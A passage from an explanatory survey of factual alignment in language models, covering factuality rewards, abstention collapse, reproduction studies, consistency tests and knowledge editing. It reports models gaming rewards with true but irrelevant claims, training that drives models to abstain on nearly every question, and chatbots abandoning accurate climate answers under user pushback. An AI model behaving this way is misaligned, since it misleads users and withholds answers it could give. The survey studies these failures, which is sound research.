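The three invented profiles of Norvik from the previous section show how the terms trade off. The single safe sentence (1 claim, 1 supported) scores 0.50 for precision, the short profile (10 claims, 8 supported) 0.73 and the long one (30 claims, 20 supported) 0.65. The 1 added to the denominator keeps the single sentence from scoring highest. If λ is 0.1 and the logarithm is natural, the detail term raises the long profile's total score to 0.950, just above the short profile's 0.947, even though the long profile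 has ten unsupported claims.

The reward includes a relevance term because a model can score well on the other two terms without answering the question. In an early run, Chen and colleagues asked who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed correct facts about immigration law. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for precision alone raised its precision from 45.0% to 69.7%, averaged over six benchmarks, but a judge preferred its answers to the untrained model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a small detail term raised precision further but lowered that preference to 36.9%. Training for precision and relevance together gave 68.1% precision, 29.0 supported claims per answer (up from 23.5) and a preference of 54.4%. They reported this version as their main result, so the weight on detail, λ, is zero in it.

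KnowRL also checks the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, because a model can reach a right answer through invented facts. Its reward has three parts:

reward = r_format + r_correct + r_fact.

The format part is +1 if the output follows the required layout and −1 if it doesn't. The correctness part is +2 for a right answer, +1 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The factual part, between 0 and 1, is the share of statements in the reasoning that a knowledge base supports.

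If the model's answer is right with probability p, the correctness part of the reward averages 3p − 1 for answering and is 1 for abstaining. On this part alone, the model does better to abstain whenever p is below 2/3. In the published results, the model mostly learned to abstain. Wrong answers on the SimpleQA sample fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, and abstentions rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. The share of right answers was 1.7% before and after.

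### When abstention takes over

Many methods use a simpler three-valued reward: 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for an error. A rational agent would follow the threshold from the previous section. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that with the common choice of L = 1, this threshold is 0.5 for every question, however hard. But training adjusts weights in small steps, and the resulting model can behave very differently from a rational agent.

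*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) showed that training can make a model abstain too little or too much. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on short factual questions from Natural Questions. With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else, the model soon stopped abstaining. With the three-valued reward, which ranks abstentions between right answers and errors, and small batches, it came to abstain on every question. Early in training, many groups of sampled answers contain only errors and abstentions. Abstentions score above average in these groups, so training reinforces them, and too few groups contain a right answer to counteract this. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, all the scores are equal and the model stops learning.

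KARL bases the reward for each response on the whole group sampled for a question. If at least one sampled answer is right, the model evidently can answer, so right answers get +1 and both errors and abstentions get −1. If none is right, abstentions get +1 and errors get −1. In a first stage, half of the training questions use the plain right-or-nothing reward, which keeps the model attempting answers. When Gao and colleagues used the plain reward for all the questions in that stage, the model stopped abstaining and never resumed, because there were no abstentions left to reinforce.

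| Reward, on Natural Questions | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Right or nothing | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Three-valued, L = 1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

Gao and colleagues rank KARL first by a combined reliability score. Under the previous section's penalty scoring, KARL beats the three-valued reward only when the penalty for an error is below 1.5 points. Above that, the more cautious model trained with the three-valued reward scores higher.

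Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, give a mathematical account of the slide into refusal, which they call a collapse law. Suppose the model answers a question with probability s, which depends on an adjustable number v. Training usually includes an anchor, a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model. The push on v is then

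s(1 − s) × [(1 + L)q − L − β(v − v₀)],

where q is the chance that the answer is right and v₀ is the starting value of v. If answering loses points on average, v falls and s approaches zero. The factor s(1 − s) then approaches zero as well, and it multiplies the anchor along with the reward, so the anchor loses its force just when the model needs pulling back. The average reward meanwhile climbs from below zero towards zero, roughly as 1/t in training time t. On a chart, the run appears to be improving.

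The collapse also requires the model to use the same weights for hard and easy questions, so that errors on the hard ones suppress answers to the easy ones. Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 500 questions of a kind it could answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01. When forced to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. In a control run that removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the median stayed at 1.000. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed by step 10 and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. The result fits Gao and colleagues' experiment, in which the untrained model was right on 41% of the questions it attempted, below the 50% needed to break even.

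Training may not apply the penalty L that the designer chose. GRPO usually divides scores by their spread within the group. If a group contains one answer and otherwise only abstentions, this division cancels the size of the penalty, and the effect is the same as setting L to 1. A designer who sets L to 9 to require 90% confidence can therefore get a threshold of 50%.

The effect of rewarding abstention also depends on how competent the model is before this training. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained models that search for evidence before answering. With a reward of 0.05 for abstaining and 0 for an error, a model that had not first learned from example searches came to abstain 99.9% of the time. A model that had first learned from example searches abstained on 24% of questions even when the reward for abstaining was 0.2.

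Che and colleagues' own solution is to take abstention out of training altogether. The model always answers and also reports a confidence c, for a reward of

αy + 1 − (y − c)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term pays most when c is the true chance of being right. The weight α must exceed 1, since otherwise the model could gain by answering hard questions worse and honestly reporting low confidence. Whoever deploys the model then chooses the confidence below which it abstains. In tests this raised accuracy and calibration together, but the tests covered only short questions and one family of models, and the researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state instead of asking it for a number.

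*FAITH* (2026) adds an estimate of the model's knowledge to the prompt. It samples several answers to each training question and uses their agreement to judge whether the model has the knowledge and whether its answer reflects it. The prompt names which of the four resulting states applies, and a reward between −2 and +2 depends on that state. A final stage retrieves passages and revises the answer. According to Amatya and colleagues, the published gain in precision was about 10 points for the full system but 1.2 without the final stage. Most of the improvement therefore came from passages retrieved at answering time.

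### Five methods on one model

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues reported the first independent attempt to reproduce FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH. They began by rebuilding each in its original setting and could not fully reproduce any of them.

FLAME's biographies improved by 2.6 points over standard training, but on ordinary instructions a judge preferred its answers only 37.7% of the time. FactAlign's released model scored 2.7 points higher on F1@100 than its starting model, while a version retrained without part of the original data scored 2.6 points lower. KnowRL's released model raised accuracy on the original paper's measure from 2.0% to 5.7%, as that paper had found. But this measure excludes abstentions, which rose from 10% to 93%, and the number of right answers fell from nine to two out of 500. FactGRPO, with about a tenth of the original training, gained 1.1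 points of precision on biographies, compared with 21 in the original. FAITH without its retrieval stage gained 0.3 points.

They then trained all five on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the 817 TruthfulQA questions, 495 requests for biographies, and 253 other factual requests (Alpaca-Fact). They used VeriScore to check the long answers.

| Model | SimpleQA right | SimpleQA wrong | TruthfulQA right | Biography precision | Alpaca-Fact precision |
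|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 15.4% | 41.6% | 35.1% | 61.8% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 42.4% | 33.8% | 62.1% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 15.5% | 43.5% | 34.3% | 59.8% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 14.6% | 40.3% | 28.1% | 58.2% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 23.1% | 34.2% | 62.4% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 17.0% | 37.4% | 10.1% |

None of the methods clearly beat the untrained model. FAITH's lead on biographies is an artefact, since its biographies averaged three words. FactGRPO's only statistically significant gain was in F1@K on biographies, from 0.325 to 0.342, measured after filtering out irrelevant claims. This gain was no longer significant when K changed from 20 to 23. The last stage of training, which followed supervised finetuning, changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points. In FactGRPO, this stage corrected 38 TruthfulQA answers but made 42 correct answers wrong.

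Amatya and colleagues trace part of the problem to claims that are true but irrelevant. Asked for a biography of a humorist called Shaolin, one FactGRPO model responded that it had no information and then described the Shaolin Temple in China. The answer received a precision reward of 0.84. That model was trained without the relevance term, but a rerun with the term behaved much the same. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained irrelevant claims, and the other methods that produced long answers did no better. Removing these claims lowered the untrained model's biography precision by 6.8 points and FactGRPO's by 4.1. The reward gives credit for irrelevant claims, but these figures don't show that training caused the model to add them.

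To check the automatic scores, two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims. They agreed on whether web evidence supported the claim in 78% of cases. Where they agreed, VeriScore matched them 84% of the time. It was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so it probably understates precision. The relevance filter was correct on 99% of the claims it kept and 55% of those it removed, so it overstates the amount of padding. The choice of evidence mattered more than the choice of method, since checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points.

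The common test also had serious limits. It used one 8-billion-parameter model and trained only small adapters, which are extra weights added to a model while its original weights stay fixed. Each method had a single run, often much shorter than the original run. FLAME was particularly disadvantaged because its training answers came from Llama-2 70B rather than the model being trained, which defeats the purpose of the method. Full-scale training might do better, and Chen and colleagues' 23-point gain came from full finetuning on far more hardware. But the use of small adapters cannot explain the loss of helpfulness in the 70-billion-parameter version of FLAME, or the 93% abstention rate of KnowRL's own released model.

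### Which stored facts a model voices

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the knowledge in a model's weights from the knowledge it expresses. The method samples eight answers to each question from the base model, keeps the claims that Wikipedia supports, and rewards later answers for covering them. A separate reward discourages claims that resemble the ones Wikipedia refuted. Training therefore targets what the model could already say on a good attempt. The paper reports better factuality scores across several model sizes.

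Much of the other evidence suggests that this training mostly changes which stored facts a model states. KnowRL turned errors into abstentions without adding right answers. The right-or-nothing reward in Gao and colleagues' experiment did add many right answers, but it also raised the share of right answers from 55.8% to 66.0% on biomedical questions from outside the training set. The model can hardly have learned those extra answers from the training questions, so it must have become better at producing facts it already stored. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model itself samples. Finetuning on outside text can add facts, but it carries the risk that Gekhman and colleagues found.

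Suppose developers apply a factuality reward in April to a model whose training text ended in February. The checker searches the web and finds no support for the claim that Ada Lind runs Norvik, so training makes that claim less likely. But if none of the model's sampled answers names Tomas Rey, the current chief executive, training doesn't make his name more likely. At best, the model learns to leave the chief executive out of a profile of the company or to say that it doesn't know.

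## Factual alignment as consistency

Factuality training depends on a checker that can look up the facts, but a tester can measure consistency, the agreement among a model's own answers, without one. If a model names Ada Lind as Norvik's chief executive in one reply and Tomas Rey in the next, someone who knows nothing about the company can tell that at least one reply is wrong. If both replies name Lind, the tester learns much less, because consistent answers can all be false.

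### Four kinds of consistency

A model can be inconsistent in at least four ways.

| Kind | What a tester asks | Inconsistent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | "Who runs Norvik?", ten times | Rey seven times, Lind three times |
| Rephrasing | "Who runs Norvik?", "Who is Norvik's chief executive?", and the same in French | Rey in English, Lind in French |
| Logic | "Does Rey run Norvik?" and "Does Lind still run Norvik?" | Yes to both |
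| Probability | "How likely is it that Lind runs Norvik?" and "How likely is it that she doesn't?" | 70% and 50% |

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question because it usually picks each word partly at random. If a model gives each answer y with probability p(y), two independent replies agree with probability Σ p(y)², the sum of the squared probabilities. For example, if a model answers Rey 70% of the time and Lind 30% of the time, two replies agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

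Logicians call a set of statements consistent if all of them could be true together. A model that says nothing meets this requirement, so many tests also require a model that states a fact to state what follows from it. For example, a model that says Norvik's chief executive is Rey should also state the converse, that Rey is the chief executive of Norvik. Both requirements assume that all the answers come from one speaker, which is debatable for a program trained on text by millions of people.

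Probabilistic coherence is consistency among degrees of confidence. For any statement A, p(not A) should equal 1 − p(A). The probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities should not add up to more than 1, so a model cannot coherently give 60% to Lind and 60% to Rey. These rules are part of the Bayesian standard of rational belief. A tester can ask a model for its probabilities or infer them from its choices, as Moon did in the abstention experiments.

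### Rephrased questions

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, built a test called ParaRel from 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, or nearly nine wordings per relation. For example, "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on", each followed by a blank, express the same fact about a television series. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which fill in missing words and do not hold conversations.

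The consistency test used only the 31 relations that allow one right answer per subject. When several answers are right, a model can change its answer between wordings without contradicting itself, for example by naming Albania and then Bulgaria as a country that borders Greece. The researchers made the task easier by restricting the models' answers to a list of suitable objects, such as television networks. For a fact with n wordings, they compared all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of answers and calculated the share that matched. They measured accuracy with one standard wording per relation.

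| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Right in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 23.1% | 100.0% | 23.1% |
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7% | 52.1% | 23.8% |

The first row is a baseline that ignores the subject and always gives the most common object for the relation. It is perfectly consistent but mostly wrong. RoBERTa-large gave far more correct answers than this baseline but did slightly worse on the strictest measure, because so many of those answers became wrong when the wording changed.

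These figures can show how much error a consistency test exposes. When a question has one right answer, every pair of answers that disagree contains at least one mistake. The error rate, averaged over all the wordings, must therefore be at least half the share of pairs that disagree:

error rate ≥ (1 − consistency)/2

For BERT-large, this implies an error rate of at least 19%. Its error rate on the standard wording was 52%, so the disagreements revealed well under half of its errors. For the baseline, the formula gives a lower bound of zero, although 77% of its answers were false. The bound would also be zero for a model that always names Lind.

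In practice, accuracy and consistency often improve together. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) compared versions of RoBERTa trained on between one million and about 30 billion tokens of text. On reasoning problems, both accuracy and consistency under rephrasing rose with the amount of text. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) used a corrected version of ParaRel, but kept the single right answer and the fixed list of candidate answers. Both versions therefore test an easier task than answering an open question put to a chatbot.

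### The reversal curse

A model that has learned that Norvik's chief executive is Tomas Rey may be unable to say which company Tomas Rey runs. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al., 2023) showed this with invented people. The researchers finetuned GPT-3 on 30 facts, each worded 30 ways, in sentences such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The largest model was right 96.7% of the time when a question gave the description and asked for the name, the same order as in training, but only 0.1% of the time when the question gave the name and asked for the description.

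For facts that put the name first, the scores were 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse. The researchers also looked for partial learning by checking whether the right name was more probable than a random one when the question gave the description. They detected no difference. Larger models, more data and extra examples of other facts in both orders did not help.

Berglund and colleagues then tested GPT-4 on facts about real people. It could name a celebrity's mother or father 79% of the time, for example that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. For the 1,573 pairs it got right, they gave it the parent's name and asked for the child. GPT-4 got 33% of these right, even though they counted an answer as correct if any of ten attempts was. This evidence is less direct, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 learned from, and its training may have discouraged it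 from discussing private individuals. But Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

The likely cause is the direction of training. Training on "Norvik's chief executive is Tomas Rey" teaches a model to produce "Tomas Rey" after "Norvik", but not "Norvik" after "Tomas Rey". GPT-4 could reverse a fact when it appeared in the prompt, so a model that searches the web can avoid the problem by finding the right page. A model that reasons in writing has more difficulty because it must first recall the fact, and the name in the question may not trigger that recall.

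Several groups have since changed how models are trained to reduce the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping the words within names in their original order. These models did far better on reversals than models trained the standard way with the same amount of computation. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a one-billion-parameter model from near zero to 50% on reversal tasks by changing the finetuning data. They also proved that even a one-layer model can overcome the curse with this kind of data, which counts against the view that the curse is an inherent limit of models that predict the next word.

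A model that passes a reversal test may still lack a single record of the fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared training methods that hide words and make the model restore them. Reversal worked only when training explicitly made the model predict the name that the later question would ask for. The models' internal representations looked more like two separate entries, one for each direction, than a single fact readable both ways. An edit could therefore change one entry and leave the other as it was.

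### Contradictions about the model's own answers

Models also contradict themselves when they judge their own answers. A model might answer "Rey" and then, when asked whether "Rey" is the right answer, say no. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) found this even in the best models of the time. Models can be inconsistent about negation too. Elazar and colleagues cite two studies from 2020 in which models tended to produce both a fact and its denial.

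Newer chatbots can contradict themselves when a user objects to an answer. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) covers a study, backed by UNESCO and University College London, in which all 15 models gave up accurate answers about the climate when users kept objecting. It is as if a user told Norvik's chatbot "No, it's still Lind", without evidence, and the chatbot apologized and gave the wrong name. The first answer shows that the model could produce the fact, so more knowledge would not obviously fix the problem. A test that asks each question once, in a neutral tone, would not detect this.

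### Repeated questions in 2026

In November 2026, researchers at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a test of whether models can answer easy questions correctly every time. It has 544 text and image prompts, such as one asking how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with one question and three close variants. The variants change the question's wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). To score well, a model must answer correctly across repeated runs and across the variants.

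The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. On the strict measure, which requires success throughout a family, they averaged 85.8%, and the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. All five scored 100% on a lenient measure, which allows several attempts and requires only one success. The difference between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the leader to 80.1 for the weakest model, so most failures on the strict measure came from models that could do the task but not reliably.

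Small error rates compound quickly. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each answer gets four in a row right 89% of the time, but sixteen in a row only 61%. A company that uses a chatbot for thousands of routine queries will notice unreliability that a casual user might miss.

However, the exam gives only indirect evidence about factual consistency. It penalizes a model that gives the same wrong answer every time, so its strict score resembles the last column of the ParaRel table more than the middle one. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a task such as counting mugs does not require a stored fact. The researchers also kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts, so the scores probably understate how reliable models are on easy questions in general.

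Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tested how consistently chatbots answer questions that depend on public facts. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and annotated the replies to 22 of them by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested matters such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact calls a chatbot consistent if it gives "materially the same answer" over time and across different wordings. It found clear failures of consistency in only a few cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Chatbots also repeatedly presented outdated information as current.

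That pattern is a real counterpart to the model that always names Lind. It also shows why consistency over time is hard to measure, since a chatbot with web search *should* change its answer about Norvik in March. Full Fact scores timeliness separately, and a tester who didn't would penalize the chatbot for updating its answer.

### Agreement between samples as evidence

Agreement can still help to distinguish knowledge from guesswork. Suppose a tester asks a question twice, in separate conversations, and gets the same answer. By Bayes' rule,

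odds that it is right = earlier odds × P(repeat if right) / P(repeat if wrong).

A matching answer is strong evidence of correctness when the model rarely repeats a wrong answer. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right and repeats its right answers 95% of the time. If its wrong answers about a birthday are guesses spread evenly over the year, it repeats a wrong date about once in 365 attempts. A match then raises the probability that the date is right from 50% to 99.7%. If its guesses about the head of a company cluster on a few familiar names, and it repeats a wrong one 30% of the time, a match raises the probability to only 76%. If it has stored the wrong name "Lind" and repeats it as readily as a true answer, the probability stays at 50%.

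Guesses tend to vary because nothing in the weights strongly favours one wrong answer over the others, whereas the weights favour a learned error as strongly as a learned truth. Agreement between answers therefore detects missing knowledge much better than false knowledge. It is of little use against outdated facts, popular misconceptions or mistakes copied across many websites. Asking a different model may not help either if both were trained on the same pages.

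The ParaRel results fit this account, though the signal was modest. When BERT-large gave the right answer for at least one wording, 65.2% of its pairs of answers agreed. When it never gave the right answer, 48.1% still agreed, always on a wrong answer. The short list of permitted answers made such chance agreement more likely than it would be in open conversation.

Test settings can also make agreement meaningless. Most models have a "temperature" setting that controls how randomly they choose words, and at zero a model normally gives the same answer to the same prompt whether or not it knows the fact. If developers reward a model for repeating itself during training, it may also learn to repeat its guesses, so that agreement no longer distinguishes guesses from knowledge.

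### Consistency as a standard

The main argument for consistency is that testing it requires no answer key. Full Fact had to write benchmark answers and annotate replies by hand, and covered only 22 questions in its first report. A program can check a model's answers to millions of questions against each other, including questions whose answers nobody has recorded and those the model can answer better than the tester. Consistency is also necessary for complete accuracy, so each contradiction is worth investigating.

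Some evidence suggests that training for consistency also improves accuracy. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* finetuned models so that their answers and their checks of those answers agreed. Across six tasks, this made the models more consistent and better at answering, checking or both, without any labelled data. This is expected if right answers pass a check more often than wrong ones, because training on agreement then mostly reinforces right answers.

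The same training lowers accuracy when a model's wrong answers are more stable than its right ones. Suppose a model wrongly names Lind in 60% of wordings and correctly names Rey in 40%, because most of the pages it learned from are older than March. Training it to always give its most common answer would raise its consistency to 100% but lower its accuracy from 40% to zero.

A model can also score high on consistency by saying very little. If it replies "I don't know" to everything, it gives the same answer under repetition and rephrasing and never contradicts itself. Requiring it to state the consequences of its claims makes no difference, because it has made none. A model asked for probabilities can be coherent on a single statement and its negation by answering 50% to both. Uniform answers are also sometimes wrong. Full Fact found that several models gave a single rule for the whole United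 Kingdom where England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different ones.

Testing for consistency does not completely remove the need for an answer key, because somebody must still decide which questions mean the same thing. Elazar and colleagues had experts correct the ParaRel wordings, then asked graduate students whether samples of them really were paraphrases, and got 95.5% agreement. "Who heads Norvik?" could refer to the chief executive or to the chair of the board, so if a model gives two names, the difference might reflect the question's ambiguity rather than an inconsistency in the model.

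Consistency is therefore better suited to finding errors than to confirming that a model is right, and it is risky as the only training objective. Reporting it alongside accuracy, or counting a fact as known only when the model gets it right in every wording, avoids the worst of these problems, but both approaches require reference answers, which measuring consistency alone does not.

### Choosing consequences and repairing contradictions

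Any statement has infinitely many consequences, most of them useless. "Rey runs Norvik" implies that Rey or Lind runs Norvik, that Rey or Napoleon runs Norvik, and so on. No one wants a model to produce these. A reasonable requirement might cover only the consequences a user is likely to ask about, but nobody can list those in advance.

Even inferring the converse of a fact needs care. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that reversing a fact means finding the right inverse relation, not just swapping the names. "Norvik employs Rey" becomes "Rey works for Norvik", and a model that inferred "Rey employs Norvik" would be wrong. A valid reversal can also have several right answers where the original had one. Rey may have only one employer, but every Norvik employee is a right answer to "Who works for Norvik?"

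Checking many claims for contradictions also takes a lot of computation. A profile of Norvik with 30 claims contains 435 pairs, and a program could compare them one by one. But three claims can contradict each other even when no two of them do: Rey runs Norvik, whoever runs Norvik lives in Oslo, and Rey does not live in Oslo. To check whether all 30 claims can be true together, a program may in the worst case have to consider 2³⁰ combinations of true and false, which is over a billion, and each further claim doubles the number. This problem is called satisfiability, and computer scientists know many shortcuts for it, but none that is fast in every case. Building consistency into training also has drawbacks. Golovneva and colleagues' method uses every word twice, and it covers only reversal.

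When a tester finds a contradiction in a model's probabilities, there is a safe way to partly repair it. If the model assigns probability a to a statement and b to its negation, and the two add up to 1 + e, subtracting e/2 from each makes them coherent. It also lowers the total squared error by e²/2, whichever statement is true. The 70% and 50% in the example at the start become 60% and 40%. If Lind does run Norvik, the squared error falls from 0.34 to 0.32, and if she doesn't, it falls from 0.74 to 0.72. The gain is small, and in April the model still gives the wrong person the higher probability.

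When two answers flatly contradict each other, no compromise is possible. Logic cannot choose between "Lind runs Norvik and Rey doesn't" and "Rey runs Norvik and Lind doesn't", because both are equally consistent. Elazar and colleagues mention a 2021 system that records a model's answers in a memory and resolves conflicts among them, but any such system needs a rule for deciding which answer to keep. *Truth in Contrast* treats English as the reference when a model's answers differ between languages, which helps only where the English answer is better. For stable facts, a sensible rule is to keep the answer with more support in the model's other statements. When a fact has just changed, though, this rule will usually keep the old answer, because years of text about Norvik under Lind outweigh a few weeks of news about Rey.

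## Factual alignment as updatable knowledge

A model trained on text up to February can be accurate and consistent about Norvik until Tomas Rey replaces Ada Lind in March. For its knowledge to be updatable, people must be able to deliberately change an answer that is out of date or was wrong from the start.

### How a right answer goes out of date

In their 2023 review, Zhang and colleagues describe a division of knowledge by what should happen to it over time. A model should retain facts that don't change, such as the boiling point of water. It should update facts that have expired, such as the name of Norvik's chief executive, and acquire new ones, such as the existence of a company founded in May. A model with fixed weights can retain facts but can't update them or acquire new ones.

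How outdated a model's knowledge is depends on the subject. *Dated Data* measured this with perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text badly. The researchers collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and looked for the month whose versions each model predicted best. Models trained on a collection called the Pile best predicted versions from March 2020, the date of the collection's Wikipedia copy. The RedPajama models best predicted versions from 2019, although their training text included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. Another model's developers had left Wikipedia's own site out of the training text. The model still best predicted versions from around January 2020, because other websites had copied the articles.

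If many business directories still carry an old profile of Norvik, a model may therefore be years behind on the company but nearly current on national elections. Asking the model for its cutoff doesn't reliably show how current its knowledge is. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares developers' stated cutoffs with the models' own answers and with dates estimated by testing. For Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, Anthropic stated January 2025 and the model answered April 2024. Testing produced two dates, February 2023 and December 2024, which may mean that the model's knowledge thinned out in stages. Claude 3 Opus answered 2021, but its tested cutoff was 2023. An engineer who edits in only the events since the official cutoff will probably miss some earlier ones that the model never learned.

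### Corrections and updates

Suppose an engineer edits a model to replace Ada Lind with Tomas Rey as chief executive of Norvik (Norvik, chief executive, Ada Lind → Tomas Rey). If Rey took over in March, the edit is an update, because the old claim used to be true. It is a correction if the claim was never true, for instance because Rey had run Norvik for years and the model picked up Lind's name from a careless article. The edit is the same in both cases, but the right answers to other questions differ.

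| Question asked in April | After a correction | After an update |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs Norvik? | Rey | Rey |
| Who ran Norvik in January? | Rey | Lind |
| Has Norvik changed its chief executive this year? | No | Yes |

Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, drew this distinction for stores of logical statements. In their terms, an update changes the store because the world has changed, as when an employer raises Joe's salary by 5%. A revision incorporates new information about a world that has stayed the same, so correcting an error is a revision. They argued that no single set of rules for changing beliefs suits every case.

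*A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* (Bonanno, 2024) gives an example in which the same new fact leads to different conclusions. A person stands outside two rooms, A and B, and believes that the lights are either on in both or off in both. If a photograph shows that the light in B is on, and nobody has entered either room, the person should conclude that the light in A is on too. Suppose instead that a robot enters B, where a motion sensor turns on the light if it is off. The light in B is then certainly on, but the person has learned nothing about whether the light in A is on.

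Bonanno also argues, in agreement with earlier work, that revision and update differ little formally. They share most axioms, and the remaining ones are stronger for revision. But whoever changes the beliefs still has to know which kind of change has occurred, because they can't work out from the logic whether somebody took a photograph or a robot entered the room. A triple such as (Norvik, chief executive, Tomas Rey) doesn't indicate the kind of change either.

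Research on editing often groups corrections of mistaken facts with updates to outdated ones. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes inserting, modifying and erasing knowledge. It divides modification into "amendment", which covers both mistaken and outdated facts, and "disruption", which makes a model give counterfactual answers. A method that treats every amendment as a correction will erase Lind's time in office, much as the edit in *History Matters* erased a former president. According to *A Dual-Axis Taxonomy of Knowledge Editing for LLMs* (Salehoof, Ramezani and colleagues, 2025), ATOKE, the benchmark introduced in *History Matters*, has a separate score for historical questions. In a Norvik version, the only correct answer to "Who was chief executive in January?" would be "Lind".

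However, an update has to add a fact about the past, not just preserve the old triple. "Lind is chief executive" has to become "Lind was chief executive until March", and the model did not previously contain the end date.

### The editing task and its four tests

Write an edit as e = (x, y), where x is a prompt and y is the answer the model should give to it. An editor E takes the original model f₀ and returns an edited model:

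f₁ = E(f₀, e)

Salehoof and colleagues define the ideal result by dividing prompts into two sets. The edit's scope contains x and all its rewordings, and every other prompt is out of scope. For any prompt z, the edited model should satisfy

f₁(z) = y if z is in scope, and f₁(z) = f₀(z) if it is not.

This rule overlooks the consequences of an edit, as the Norvik example shows. "Which company does Tomas Rey run?" is not a rewording of "Who runs Norvik?", so under the rule it is out of scope and the model should answer as before. But the answer should change to "Norvik", not to "Rey", which answers the edited question. A formula in Zhang, Yao and colleagues' study has the same problem because it requires all knowledge except the edited fact to stay the same. Researchers therefore test for consequences separately.

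*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song et al., 2026) gives formulas for the four usual tests. In the table, f(x) is model f's most probable answer, and I(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if false.

| Test | Formula | Norvik question | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | average of I(f₁(x) = y) over the edits themselves | "Who is Norvik's chief executive?" | Tomas Rey |
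| Generalization | average of I(f₁(x) = y) over rewordings of the edits | "Who is in charge at Norvik?" | Tomas Rey |
| Locality | average of I(f₁(x) = f₀(x)) over unrelated prompts | "What does Norvik make?" | The same as before the edit |
| Portability | average of I(f₁(x) = y) over consequences of the edits | "Which company does Tomas Rey run?" | Norvik |

None of these formulas measures whether an edit is true. Reliability compares the model's answer with the one the engineer chose, so a misspelled or invented name can score 100%. Locality compares the edited model's answers with the original model's, whether or not the original was right. If the original model wrongly answered that Norvik makes bicycles and the edited model correctly answers pumps, the change counts as a locality failure.

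Portability covers several kinds of consequence. Zhang, Yao and colleagues include aliases, such as asking about Norvik by its stock-market abbreviation, and reasoning in steps, such as working out that a new US president changes the answer to "Who is the First Lady of the United States?" A third kind is reversal, as in the Norvik question in the table. One of their locality tests asks about other attributes of the same subject, such as Norvik's headquarters. Another covers relations with several right answers. If Norvik appoints Rey to its board, the model should list him along with the other directors.

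Published scores can be hard to compare because researchers name their metrics differently. Zhang, Yao and colleagues combine reliability and generalization into "edit success", while other researchers use that term for reliability alone. Some earlier work also scored the change in an answer's probability. Zhang, Yao and colleagues object that the new answer can become more probable without the model actually giving it. If an edit raises the probability of "Rey" from 1% to 30% while "Lind" stays at 60%, the model will still usually answer "Lind".

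### One edit or many

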